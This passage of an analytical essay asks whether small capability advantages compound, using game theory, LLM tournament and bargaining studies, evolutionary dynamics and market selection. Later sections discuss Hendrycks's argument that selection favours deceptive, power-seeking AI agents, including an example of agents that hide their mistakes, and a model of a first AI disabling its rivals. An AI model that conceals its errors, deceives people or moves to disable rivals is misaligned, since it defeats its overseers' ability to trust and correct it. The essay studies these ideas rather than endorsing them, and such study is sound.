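The five-state plan beats the even plan by five states to four. The spoiler beats the five-state plan by the same margin, because it takes the first state and wins the four empty ones with a single trip each. But the even plan beats the spoiler by eight states to one. If only these three plans play each other, each wins one match and loses one, so they all get the same Elo rating. Equal ratings predict even odds in every match, although every result is certain.

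Adding copies of one plan changes the ratings, even though the plans themselves stay the same. Suppose eight candidates use the even plan, one uses the five-state plan and one uses the spoiler. The five-state plan comes first, with eight wins in nine matches, and the spoiler comes last, with one. Elo ratings fitted to these results would give the five-state plan a 98% chance of beating the spoiler, although it always loses that match.

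Game theorists can avoid this distortion by rating agents at an equilibrium instead of averaging over all entrants. With the three plans, the equilibrium is to choose each with probability 1/3. Adding seven more copies of the even plan divides its 1/3 among eight copies, so the three plans still receive equal ratings.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by treating evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, choose models to answer it. The prompt player gains by finding prompts that separate the models, and the king and the rebel each gain when their model gives the better answer. The rebel also receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it from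 the equilibrium strategy, so the highest possible rating is zero.

A simulation compared the methods by repeatedly adding a new model designed to get the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most often, while equilibrium ratings led them to keep improving across different skills. This is a good reason not to treat a lead on a popular leaderboard as a lead in general ability.

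Equilibrium ratings have problems too. Three-player games can have many equilibria, so someone has to choose a rule for selecting one. The ratings also don't forecast who will win. In the field of ten candidates, for example, the five-state plan beats almost everyone, and a candidate facing that field should use it.

### Humans against language models

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three tournaments of this version of Colonel Blotto. The first had only human entries, 205 of them valid. The second added entries from language models, and the third had 207 entries each from humans and models. Each entry was a single allocation of trips and played one match against every other entry. The deadline was in November 2025, so the models were from that year, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

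In the third tournament, humans won an average of 4.63 states per match and the models won 4.37. Humans would have received 51.4% of a prize divided according to states won. But they took all ten top places, so a prize for the top ten would have gone entirely to them.

Humans and models submitted very different kinds of plan, which the average doesn't show. About 48% of the human entries made more than 11 trips to exactly five states, compared with 19% of the models' entries. Another 27% of the models' entries made more than 11 trips to only one state, as an even split does. The best human plans typically concentrated on about five states but still sent a few trips to the others, which protects them against something like the spoiler.

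A plan could win more states on average but earn fewer points. In the third tournament, human plans with seven strong states won an average of 5.58 states per match, while those with five won 4.86. Each match was worth one point for a win and half a point for a tie, but the plans with five strong states earned about 44 more points after adjusting for the players' age, education and other characteristics. Plans with seven strong states probably beat even splits by large margins, which earned no extra points, and lost narrowly to more concentrated plans.

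Changing the opponents also changed the order at the top. The allocation that won the first two tournaments finished fourth in the third tournament. Among the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294.1 points and Grok 4 290.5, but each average comes from only nine entries. Even human plans of the same type typically differed by about 30 points, so the 3.6-point gap between the two models could easily be luck.

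### Bargaining over a larger gain

One side's gain in Colonel Blotto is always the other's loss. In bargaining, both sides can gain. A more capable agent may find a deal that is worth more in total, take a larger share from a weaker partner, or do both. Suppose two equal agents would split a gain of 100 evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, raises the total to 110 and takes 60% of it, the weaker agent gets 44 instead of 50.

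*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this with more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. The models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers varied the models' capability, the number of agents and how strongly their interests conflicted. More capable agents increased the joint gain and extracted more from weaker ones. Bargaining shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models.

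In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a bigger capability gap had less effect in treaty negotiations than in the other two games. Giving models more tokens for reasoning did not reliably improve their results, and greater capability sometimes stopped helping under intense competition.

A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measures exploitation against a fair division. In two of its games, the fair division is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Signs of exploitation were strongest in dividing items and in negotiating diplomatic accords. If the accords are the same game as the treaties, this result is somewhat at odds with the conference study's finding that treaty bargaining was the most stable of the three.

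In the supply-chain bargaining experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), flagship models achieved 98.9% of the best possible joint gain, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. But flagship models took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree, compared with 2.93 for mid-tier models. If each round of delay reduces the gain by more than about 8%, the mid-tier models end up with slightly more.

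*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with business-school students on cases from a negotiation course. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, GPT-5 achieved a joint gain of 0.960 and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 0.800, while human pairs averaged 0.874. The researchers then added software that prompted the models to track the other side's interests and plan each round. GPT-5 rose only to 0.970 but Claude rose to 0.903, which cut the gap from 0.160 to 0.067.

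GPT-5's advantage over the students also depended on the case. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, it took 60.3% of the gain on average. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with seven terms, the students took 53.8%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The students had been coached for the job negotiation just beforehand, so the type of negotiation may not explain the whole change.

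An agent's role can matter as much as the case. In simulated consumer sales, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) paired different models with GPT-3.5. A price-based measure of bargaining strength varied by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling, but only 2.6% depending on which was buying. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that some leading models consistently exploited weaker ones across several bargaining games, so an advantage can carry over from one game to another. But both papers compared models that differ in many ways, and a much stronger model's consistent advantage doesn't imply that a model that is 1% better would have one too.

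### How many games it takes to see a small gap

Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% takes about 9,600 independent games, the number at which the usual 95% margin of error shrinks to one percentage point. Distinguishing 50.25% from 50% takes about 154,000 games.

Most tournaments between language models are far smaller. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for coding agents, began with ten participants that each played the others once, for 45 matches. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for each other, had 918 duels, three for each ordered pairing. All three duels gave the same result in 61% of pairings, and the winner changed in 18%. Fair coin flips would give three identical results a quarter of the time. But the figures combine close pairings with lopsided ones, so they can't show how often a slightly better model would win.

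Poker needs more repetition because the cards add luck. *CATArena* used 100 rounds of 200 to 720 hands and aimed for results that fluctuated by less than 5%. That is enough to find large differences but not to rank two agents that are 1% apart.

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent tournament for studying small gaps between models. They generated 50 new betting games, which the models could not have memorised, and collected 40,412 matches among 12 models. Opponents played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that neither benefited from a better position. GPT-6 Astra came first with 0.72 chips per game above the average model, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.94. That interval includes the scores of the next three models, GPT-5.4 (0.64), Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.63) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.63).

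The 0.01-chip gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Resolving a gap that small would take more than 100 times as many deals. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 chips per game to 5.6. Part of this increase came from larger payoffs, and the top six models still couldn't be separated.

The tournament showed little sign of cycles. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the model ranked higher overall came out ahead, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. But ranking the models by matches won instead of chips gave a somewhat different order, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. When two models are close, which one is ahead may depend on whether the prize rewards chips or matches won.

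Even a larger sample would not show what caused a small gap, because two commercial models differ in training, size and typical behavior all at once. Jones could isolate the effect of computing power better, and his agents played about 700 million matches. But each pair played only 1,024, so each win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and he increased the width and depth of his networks only by doubling them. The 50.3% win rate for 1% more computing power therefore assumes that a smooth curve fitted to much larger differences also holds for tiny ones.

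The betting tournament also didn't let small gains build up. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches. A model that won 0.01 more chips per game couldn't use the extra chips to make larger bets, buy more computing power or run more copies of itself.

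## Growth, selection and replacement by the slightly fitter

When two types of agent compete and the more successful one is copied more, a small advantage can compound until the better type replaces the other. Whether this happens, and how long it takes, depends on how the two types grow and what limits their growth.

### From growth rates to shares

Suppose two types of AI agent, A and B, run on a fixed number of servers. They multiply at rates a and b per period, and the operators delete agents at random to make room for new copies. Let x be A's share of the population. To keep the total constant, the operators have to delete agents at the average growth rate, ax + b(1 − x). A's share therefore changes at the rate

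x′ = x × [a − ax − b(1 − x)] = (a − b) x (1 − x)

This is the replicator equation for two types. If a is greater than b, A's share rises towards 100%. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, derive the same result for two self-copying molecules in a tank with an outflow. No mixture of the two can persist, and the only stable state contains only the faster type.

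If A and B grow exponentially at rates a and b, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e^(a − b) per period. When a − b is 0.01, A takes ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 periods, to go from 50% to 99% of the total. Going from 1% to 50% takes just as long, and a type that starts as one agent in a thousand takes about 690 periods to reach half.

If one type of agent copies itself 1% faster than another, its growth advantage is 1% of the other's growth rate, which is usually not 1% per period. Suppose type B doubles every ten days, a growth rate of about 0.069 per day, and type A's rate is 1% higher. The difference is about 0.0007 per day, so A needs about 18 years to go from half the population to 99%. AI developers would probably have replaced both types long before then.

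The advantage also has to last. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, note that the ratio of two populations grows at a rate equal to the difference between their current growth rates, whatever the reasons for those rates. If A grows faster in even-numbered periods and B grows faster by the same amount in odd-numbered ones, the ratio has no long-term trend.

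Replacement also requires turnover. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) shows that types with different growth rates can all survive under a version of logistic growth, in which growth slows as the population approaches a ceiling. Suppose two types of agent, A and B, start in equal numbers on a fixed set of servers, A's growth rate is 1% higher, and the combined population grows a thousandfold before the servers are full. If no agents are deleted, A's share stays at 51.7%. If agents were deleted at random, A's share would tend to keep growing, because A would fill more than its current share of the empty places.

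### Chance in a finite population

The replicator equation leaves out luck, which matters most when a type has few copies. The Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, adds it. As *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) describes it, each step has two parts:

1. Choose one agent to copy, with probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Choose one agent at random, remove it and put the copy in its place.

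Let A have fitness r and B have fitness 1. Eventually one type replaces the other, which biologists call fixation. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) derives the chance that the survivor is A. However many As there are, the next change in their number is r times as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the problem is the same as gambler's ruin. If i of the N agents are As at the start, A takes over with probability

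(1 − r⁻ⁱ) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

If the types are equally fit, the probability is simply i/N.

| Population | Starting number of As | A takes over if 1% fitter | A takes over if equally fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 5.5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 52.5% | 50% |

In the large population, a single newcomer with a 1% advantage is ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but it still fails 99 times out of 100, usually while it has only a few copies. A software developer who can afford it can get around this problem by starting with 70 copies, or 300. Starting with 300 would raise the chance of taking over to about 95%.

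Random changes in the shares are called drift. In a population of 1,000 agents, selection raises A's share from 50% by about 0.25 percentage points in one generation (the time it takes for the agents to be replaced once on average), while drift typically moves it up or down by 2.2 points. But selection always acts in the same direction, so its total effect overtakes that of drift after about 80 generations. In a population of 20, drift moves the share by about 16 points per generation and usually eliminates one type within about 14 generations. Selection would move the share by only 3 or 4 points in that time.

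As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the fitness advantage is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of agents, and selection dominates when it is much larger. A 1% advantage is therefore large among 1,000 agents, where 1/N is 0.1%, but hardly matters among 20, where 1/N is 5%. A newcomer that is 1% less fit takes over a population of 20 about 4.5% of the time, but a population of 1,000 less than once in two million attempts.

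The right value of N for AI agents is unclear. If one company runs a million copies of a model and replaces them all when it changes supplier, those copies don't come and go independently. A market with a million running agents but only 20 customers, each choosing one supplier for all its agents, may behave more like a population of 20. Luck could then decide between two nearly equal suppliers, even with a million agents running.

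### Three laws of growth

So far, each type has grown in proportion to its numbers. Eörs Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist, and his colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. Let a type grow according to

x′ = k xᵖ

where x is now its size, k measures how well it copies itself and p determines how growth depends on size. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each copy contributes less as the population grows, and if p is above 1, each copy contributes more.

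Kamimura and Kaneko work out which type survives in each case when the total size is fixed. The table shows what their results imply for a type whose k is 1% higher than its rival's.

| Growth law | Final share if it starts at 50% | Final share if it starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below exponential (p = ½) | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Above exponential (p = 2) | 100% | 0% |

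Below-exponential growth leads to what Szathmáry called "survival of everybody". Chemists first observed it in short strands of genetic material that copy themselves without enzymes. A strand and its copy tend to stick together, and neither can be copied again until they separate. As a type becomes common, its strands spend more of their time paired up, so a rare type grows proportionally faster than a common one. With p = ½, the final ratio of two competing types is the square of the ratio of their k values, so a type with twice its rival's k ends up with only 80% of the population.

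Meszéna and Szathmáry show that whether the fitter type replaces the other depends on what slows each type's growth. If strands pair only with their own kind, a common type mostly slows itself, so the two can coexist. If strands pair with any other strand, both types slow equally and the fitter one takes over. By analogy, two AI services can coexist if each one's growth overloads its own support staff, but they lack this protection if growth by either raises the price of chips that both need.

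The formula also exaggerates how safe rare types are. It makes the growth rate per copy infinite as a type's numbers approach zero, so no type can ever die out. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026), Kovács, Barabás, Szathmáry and colleagues modelled the pairing of strands explicitly and found definite limits on how many types can coexist. A newcomer can invade only if its growth rate when rare exceeds the rate at which the residents replace their losses.

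They also found that an exponentially growing type can dominate the others even if it copies itself more slowly. Suppose type S grows at 3/(1 + s) percent per day, where s is its size, while type E always grows at 1%. S starts out growing three times as fast, but its growth rate falls to 1% when it reaches a size of 2. S stays at that size, and E fills the remaining room. If there is room for a total size of 10, E reaches 8, and if there is room for 100, E reaches 98.

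When growth is faster than exponential, starting size also affects which type wins. For p = 2, the winner is the type with the larger product of k and starting size, so a type that is 1% better loses to one that starts 2% ahead. *Hypercycle* describes the same effect in sets of molecules that help each other replicate. Once one set has won, even a more efficient set is very unlikely to displace it. *The monetary growth order* (2012) argues that increasing returns have a similar effect in economics, and calls this effect "survival of the common".

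### When a short lead becomes decisive

A common argument that a short lead in AI could become decisive relies on above-exponential growth. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, so the leader improves faster than its rivals and the gap widens. If p = 2, doubling an AI's capability quadruples its rate of improvement.

Take two developers whose AIs both follow x′ = x², one starting at 1.01 and the other at 1.00. The solution is

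x(t) = x(0) / (1 − x(0)t)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/x(0). The leader gets there at t = 0.990, when the follower has reached 101.

| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.98 | 50.0 | 99.0 | 1.98 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,100 | 101 |

The lead is only 11% when the follower has improved tenfold, and becomes overwhelming only after the follower has improved about a hundredfold. The formula has to fail at some point, because nothing real becomes infinite. If limits on chips, electricity or experiments end the acceleration after a tenfold improvement, the lead is 11%, but if they end it after a ten-thousandfold improvement, the leader may be about a hundred times ahead when it reaches the limit.

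The result is also very sensitive to p. With p = 1.1, growth is still faster than exponential, but the follower improves by a factor of about 10³⁰ before the leader's value becomes infinite. So evidence that AI progress is accelerating wouldn't by itself show that a 1% lead will become decisive. For that, the acceleration has to be strong and last through a large improvement.

Measuring the lead in time gives a similar result. If p = 2 and the follower's first doubling takes six months, the 1% lead amounts to less than four days. A developer one month ahead would reach the point where the formula becomes infinite when its rival had improved about twelvefold. All these calculations assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

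A lead can also be decisive because the leader uses it to stop everyone else. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. The first AI capable of disabling its rivals needs some time to prepare an attack. The second AI arrives after a lag and needs some time to prepare a defence. The first AI prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time

A one-day lead is enough if the attack takes 10 days to prepare and the defence takes 9.5, but not if the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 3. If defence takes longer than attack, the first AI wins with almost no lead.

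In one example where the times are uncertain, the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the defence 3 and the lag 15, and the first AI has about a 0.3% chance of prevailing. With the same spreads, a lag of 25 would give it a 32% chance and a lag of 30 a 75% chance. A few extra units of lag therefore change the odds substantially only near the threshold.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, partly because an attacker may need only one flaw the defender has missed. They acknowledge that defences could become faster if defenders invest enough to find most of the flaws. The model also assumes that the first AI wants to disable its rivals and attacks as soon as it can. It does not cover developers that compete only for customers.

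The ratings Stanford HAI published for March 2026 are close together, which doesn't look like the result of a runaway lead. But a single set of ratings can't show how long anyone has led or whether the gaps are growing. The ratings also come from user votes, which may be a poor measure of what matters for this argument, how much an AI speeds up research.

### Early luck that lasts

In the replicator equation, a type with a constant growth advantage steadily gains ground. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, studied a case in which it can fall behind for an extremely long time. Two agents compete for wealth that arrives one unit at a time. If the fitter agent has X units, its rival has Y, and the fitness ratio is r, the next unit goes to the fitter agent with probability

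rX / (rX + Y)

Wealth therefore attracts more wealth. The model could describe a market in which each new customer is more likely to choose the supplier that already has more customers.

When two agents are equally fit, early luck can give one a permanent lead. If both start with one unit, each is equally likely to end up ahead. When one agent is fitter, it always takes the lead eventually and keeps it, but this can take a long time. In one simulated run, an agent that was 10% fitter overtook its rival for good only after 69,426 steps. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent 20% or 50% fitter won quickly with the same sequence of random numbers.

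A rough calculation that ignores chance shows why catching up takes so long. If one agent is 10% fitter, its wealth X grows in proportion to Y^1.1, where Y is the weaker agent's wealth, so the ratio X/Y grows only as Y^0.1. If early luck has given the weaker agent three times as much wealth as the fitter one, the weaker agent's wealth must grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, before the fitter agent draws level. New wealth arrives at a constant rate while the total grows, so each new unit changes the shares less than the last one did.

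Jiang and colleagues also prove that the chance of a contest still being unsettled falls slowly. When each competitor starts with one unit and one has a 10% advantage, halving that chance eventually takes at least about 1,000 times as many steps as have already passed. With a 1% advantage, it takes at least 10³⁰ times as many. If wealth didn't attract wealth, the upper bound on that chance would halve about every 305 steps with a 10% advantage.

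A larger initial stake helps the fitter agent far more than a small improvement in fitness. With a larger stake, the agent depends less on the first few draws, much as a newcomer in the Moran process is safer with 70 copies than with one. If the agent has a 1% advantage and there are 100 units at the start, it eventually takes only about twice as many steps to halve the chance that the contest is still unsettled.

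The theorem that the fitter agent always wins therefore has little practical use when the fitness gap is small and both agents start small. A weaker supplier could lead for as long as the market exists, and anyone judging the two by market share would mistake it for the better one.

### Niches and payoffs that depend on numbers

A type can also survive permanently because it is better at a particular task. Suppose A scores 1.03 at translation and 0.99 at coding, while B scores 1.00 at both. A is 1% better on average. If customers choose a separate agent for each task, A takes over translation and B keeps coding. If each customer has to choose one agent for an equal mix of both tasks, A can take the whole market.

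In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) simulated learners that competed on data from six areas, including weather, traffic and cryptocurrency trading. Conditions changed over time, and only the best learner in each round updated its beliefs and its preference for that round's conditions. The learners' specialisation averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li removed an explicit bonus for specialising, it was still above 0.30 in every area, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline.

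The experiments show that competition can separate learners that start out identical, but not that it generally will, because the rule that only winners update is itself likely to produce specialists. A single win in a storm strengthens a learner's preference for storms, while the losers learn nothing from it.

In other cases, a type's success depends on how common it is. If two AI agents need the same communication protocol to trade with each other, a new protocol is useless to its first adopter. Suppose two agents that both use the new protocol earn 6 each, two that use the old one earn 4 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A population that has fully switched earns 50% more, but an adopter does worse than average until 40% of the others have switched.

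*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives the one-third rule for such cases. In a large population where payoffs affect fitness only slightly, a single adopter's chance of eventually taking over exceeds the neutral 1/N only if the break-even share is below one third. The new protocol's break-even share is 40%, so its chance is worse than that of a protocol with no advantage or disadvantage. If it paid 7 and the old one paid 3, the break-even share would be 30% and its chance would be better than neutral.

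The newcomer in that second case starts at a disadvantage but still has a better-than-neutral chance of taking over. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) therefore separates four questions, two for each type: whether a single newcomer is fitter than the residents, and whether its chance of taking over exceeds the neutral value of 1/N. Only 8 of the 16 combinations of answers are possible. Testing a new agent against a population of incumbents answers only one of the four questions.

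Being rare can also help. A 2026 study by Marta Couto, Fernando Santos and Christian Hilbe, summarised by the University of Amsterdam, examined learners that differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. One of its games is the snowdrift game. In the summary's example, people who share an office kitchen all want it clean and would rather someone else did it, but if nobody else will, cleaning it is better than leaving the mess.

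Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 3 to each of two colleagues, and cleaning it alone reduces the cleaner's payoff by 2. A colleague who tracks payoffs closely learns that cleaning alone yields 1, while a dirty kitchen yields 0. If the other colleague is slow to respond and rarely cleans, the attentive one does the work and gets 1, and the slow one gets 3. The less responsive learner does better because the other adapts to it.

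In a donation game, where helping always leaves the helper worse off, the more responsive learner does better because it learns sooner to stop helping. Coordination games can lead to a population with both kinds of learner. Even in the snowdrift game, long-run responsiveness usually rises at first and then settles at a moderate level. These mathematical models and simulations show that an ability to optimise can help in one game and hurt in another, so a small lead in that ability doesn't determine which type will spread.

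### Copying and errors

The growth advantage may also disappear because the losing side copies the winner. Suppose A's advantage over B starts at 0.01 per period, and copying halves it every 100 periods. Starting from half the population, A levels off at 81% of the population instead of approaching 100%. If copying halves the advantage every 10 periods, A reaches only about 54%. A developer can stay ahead of its imitators only if it keeps finding new advantages to replace the ones they copy.

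In *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) simulated agents that gather resources and reproduce. Some never learned during their lifetimes, some learned but passed on only what they had inherited, and some passed on what they had learned. The agents that passed on what they had learned did best when learning used few resources, while those that never learned did best when it used many. Passing on learned traits also helped when the environment changed quickly but was a disadvantage when it changed slowly.

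A developer can spread a learned improvement to all its agents at once by copying a trained model or installing an update on every machine. This can protect a leader if only the leader can make the copies, but the improvement also spreads to rivals if they can get the model or imitate its behaviour.

Copying errors can make the slower type win. *What it takes to solve the Origin(s) of Life* (2023) describes this as "survival of the flattest". Suppose A makes 1.01 copies for every copy B makes, but half of A's altered copies don't work, compared with a tenth of B's. If 0.1% of all copies are altered, A still grows faster. If more than about 2.5% are altered, B grows faster because more of its copies work.

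Exact copies of a model's files would rarely have this problem. It matters more when developers repeatedly retrain or modify a model for new uses. A model that performs slightly worse may then spread further than a slightly better one if it keeps working after each modification.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must keep some traits of earlier ones, and some variants must propagate more than others. He reasons that developers build many different agents, base new versions on old ones, and deploy the more successful ones more widely.

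He then argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour agents that act with little human oversight, because an organisation that checks every decision may lose to one that doesn't. He expects selection to gradually spread selfish traits, such as deceiving people and seeking power, even if most developers would prefer agents without them.

Lewontin's conditions establish that selection can occur, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours. Suppose agents that hide their mistakes gain customers 1% faster per month because they look more reliable. Under the replicator equation, they would go from half the market to 99% in about 38 years, long enough for a regulator or a new product to interrupt the process. With a 20% advantage, they would need less than two years. If customers can detect the concealment and leave, hiding mistakes becomes a disadvantage.

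Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like the domestication of animals than evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to keep and may favor obedient, harmless ones, much as breeders selected dogs for docility. Even intense market competition wouldn't necessarily produce selfish agents if customers don't want them. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

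The outcome depends mainly on whether people can see the traits they are choosing. A breeder can tell whether a dog bites, but a company may not be able to tell whether an agent is honest or only good at appearing honest. Selecting agents that pass a test favours both kinds, and it favours the dishonest kind if dishonesty also makes an agent cheaper or more impressive. Hendrycks proposes designing AIs with better motives, restricting what they can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation. In terms of the replicator equation, the first two change which types enter the population, and the third changes their growth rates.

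## Markets and the survival of slightly worse traders

Markets can select among traders without copying any of them, because winning bets transfer money from one trader to another. Under the market selection hypothesis, this process favours traders with more accurate beliefs and eventually drives out the others. If it holds, a trader whose forecasts are only slightly worse than a rival's should slowly lose almost everything. Economists have proved a version of the hypothesis for equally patient traders, but a very small difference in patience can reverse the outcome.

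### How the hypothesis developed

The hypothesis began as an argument about firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones. He compared competition to a race, where the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. In 1953, Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, since firms that don't would tend to disappear. Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors in 1964. He reasoned that better forecasters would accumulate wealth, which would give them more influence on prices and bring prices closer to true values.

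Later work showed that profit and survival can conflict. Dutta and Radner studied firms that maximise the expected dividends they pay their owners, with later dividends discounted. Such a firm keeps only a limited amount of cash, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that hoards cash may be worth less to its owners but last longer.

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the trader who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth wins. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs $0.58. Each dollar spent on tickets returns $1.03 on average, so a trader who knows the true odds and cares only about average wealth bets everything on heads, and loses it all the first time the coin lands tails.

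Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that when traders choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out inaccurate traders with the same discount factor. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved more generally that in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs determine which traders survive in the long run. A trader "vanishes" in this theory if its consumption falls towards zero.

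### Two traders and a biased coin

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates the result with traders who have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption always adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a trader with discount factor γ spends a fraction 1 − γ of its wealth in each round and invests the rest. It divides the investment among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is.

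Take the same coin, and suppose one trader correctly believes that heads has a probability of 60% while the other believes 58%. The accurate trader puts 60% of its investment on heads and 40% on tails, and its rival puts 58% and 42%. Both pay the same prices. If they are equally patient, heads multiplies the accurate trader's wealth relative to its rival's by 0.60/0.58, a gain of 3.4%. Tails multiplies it by 0.40/0.42, a loss of 4.8%. Because heads is more common, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

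0.6 ln(0.60/0.58) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.42) ≈ 0.000825 per round

This number is the relative entropy between the truth and the second trader's belief. In general, if outcome s has a true probability p(s) and a trader believes it is q(s), the relative entropy is

D = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

The relative entropy between the true probabilities and a trader's belief is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. Here it works like the growth advantage in the replicator equation, so the less accurate trader's wealth falls tenfold relative to the other's in about ln 10 / 0.000825, or 2,800, rounds.

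Patience enters through the survival index:

survival index = ln γ − D

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Suppose an accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.959 and a less accurate one has 0.960, so they spend 4.1% and 4.0% of their wealth per round. Their indices are −0.04186 and −0.04165. The less accurate trader has the higher index, so it survives and the accurate one vanishes. The accurate trader takes about 10,600 rounds to fall behind tenfold.

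The table shows how much patience makes up for different errors.

| Belief about heads | Relative entropy | Rounds to fall behind tenfold if equally patient | Discount factor needed to match an accurate trader with 0.959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.00021 | 11,100 | 0.9592 |
| 58% | 0.00082 | 2,800 | 0.9598 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 450 | 0.9639 |
| 50% | 0.0201 | 114 | 0.9785 |

For small errors, relative entropy grows with the square of the error, so halving an error cuts the resulting disadvantage to about a quarter. The disadvantage from impatience is proportional to the difference in discount factors. When two traders are almost equal in accuracy and patience, the difference in patience therefore tends to matter more.

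An agent's patience is one of its values, so a small difference in values can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. The accurate trader in the example prefers to spend more now, and its plan is the best one available at market prices by its own standards, so it isn't making a mistake. The outcome is a problem only for someone who cares which trader controls the wealth later.

The result also depends on how often the traders can bet. If each round had two independent coin tosses instead of one, the relative entropy would double to 0.00165 while the gap in patience stayed the same, and the accurate trader would survive. An AI system that makes thousands of independent bets a day could therefore spend slightly more than its rivals and still outlast them, as long as its small lead in accuracy applied to all of its bets.

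### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index does not include the traders' utility functions. The reason is that in a complete market, traders exchange claims until no further trade would benefit both sides. After any history h of t rounds, two traders' consumption levels c₁ and c₂ then satisfy

u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = constant × (γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ × P₂(h)/P₁(h)

where u′ is the satisfaction from a little extra consumption and P(h) is the probability that a trader originally gave to the history. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a quantity that converges to trader 2's survival index minus trader 1's.

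If trader 2 has the higher index, the ratio on the left grows without limit. Total consumption is bounded, so u₂′ can't fall to zero, and u₁′ must grow without limit. Blume and Easley assume that this happens only as consumption approaches zero, so trader 1 vanishes. The same assumption keeps a trader from betting everything on heads, because its marginal utility would grow without limit as its consumption after tails approached zero.

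Attitudes to risk still affect how quickly the less accurate trader falls behind. With logarithmic utility, where u′(c) = 1/c, its consumption falls behind tenfold in about 2,800 rounds. If both traders were more cautious, with u′(c) = 1/c², this would take about 5,600 rounds.

If the economy keeps growing, attitudes to risk can also decide who survives. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) studies a model in which the survival index also depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as a person gets richer. A more risk-averse trader who expects to be richer later prefers to spend more now. Suppose the two traders are equally patient and the economy grows by 2% per round. If the accurate trader's risk aversion is 1.05 and its rival's is 1.00, the rival survives even though it wrongly believes the probability is 58%.

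### More than two traders

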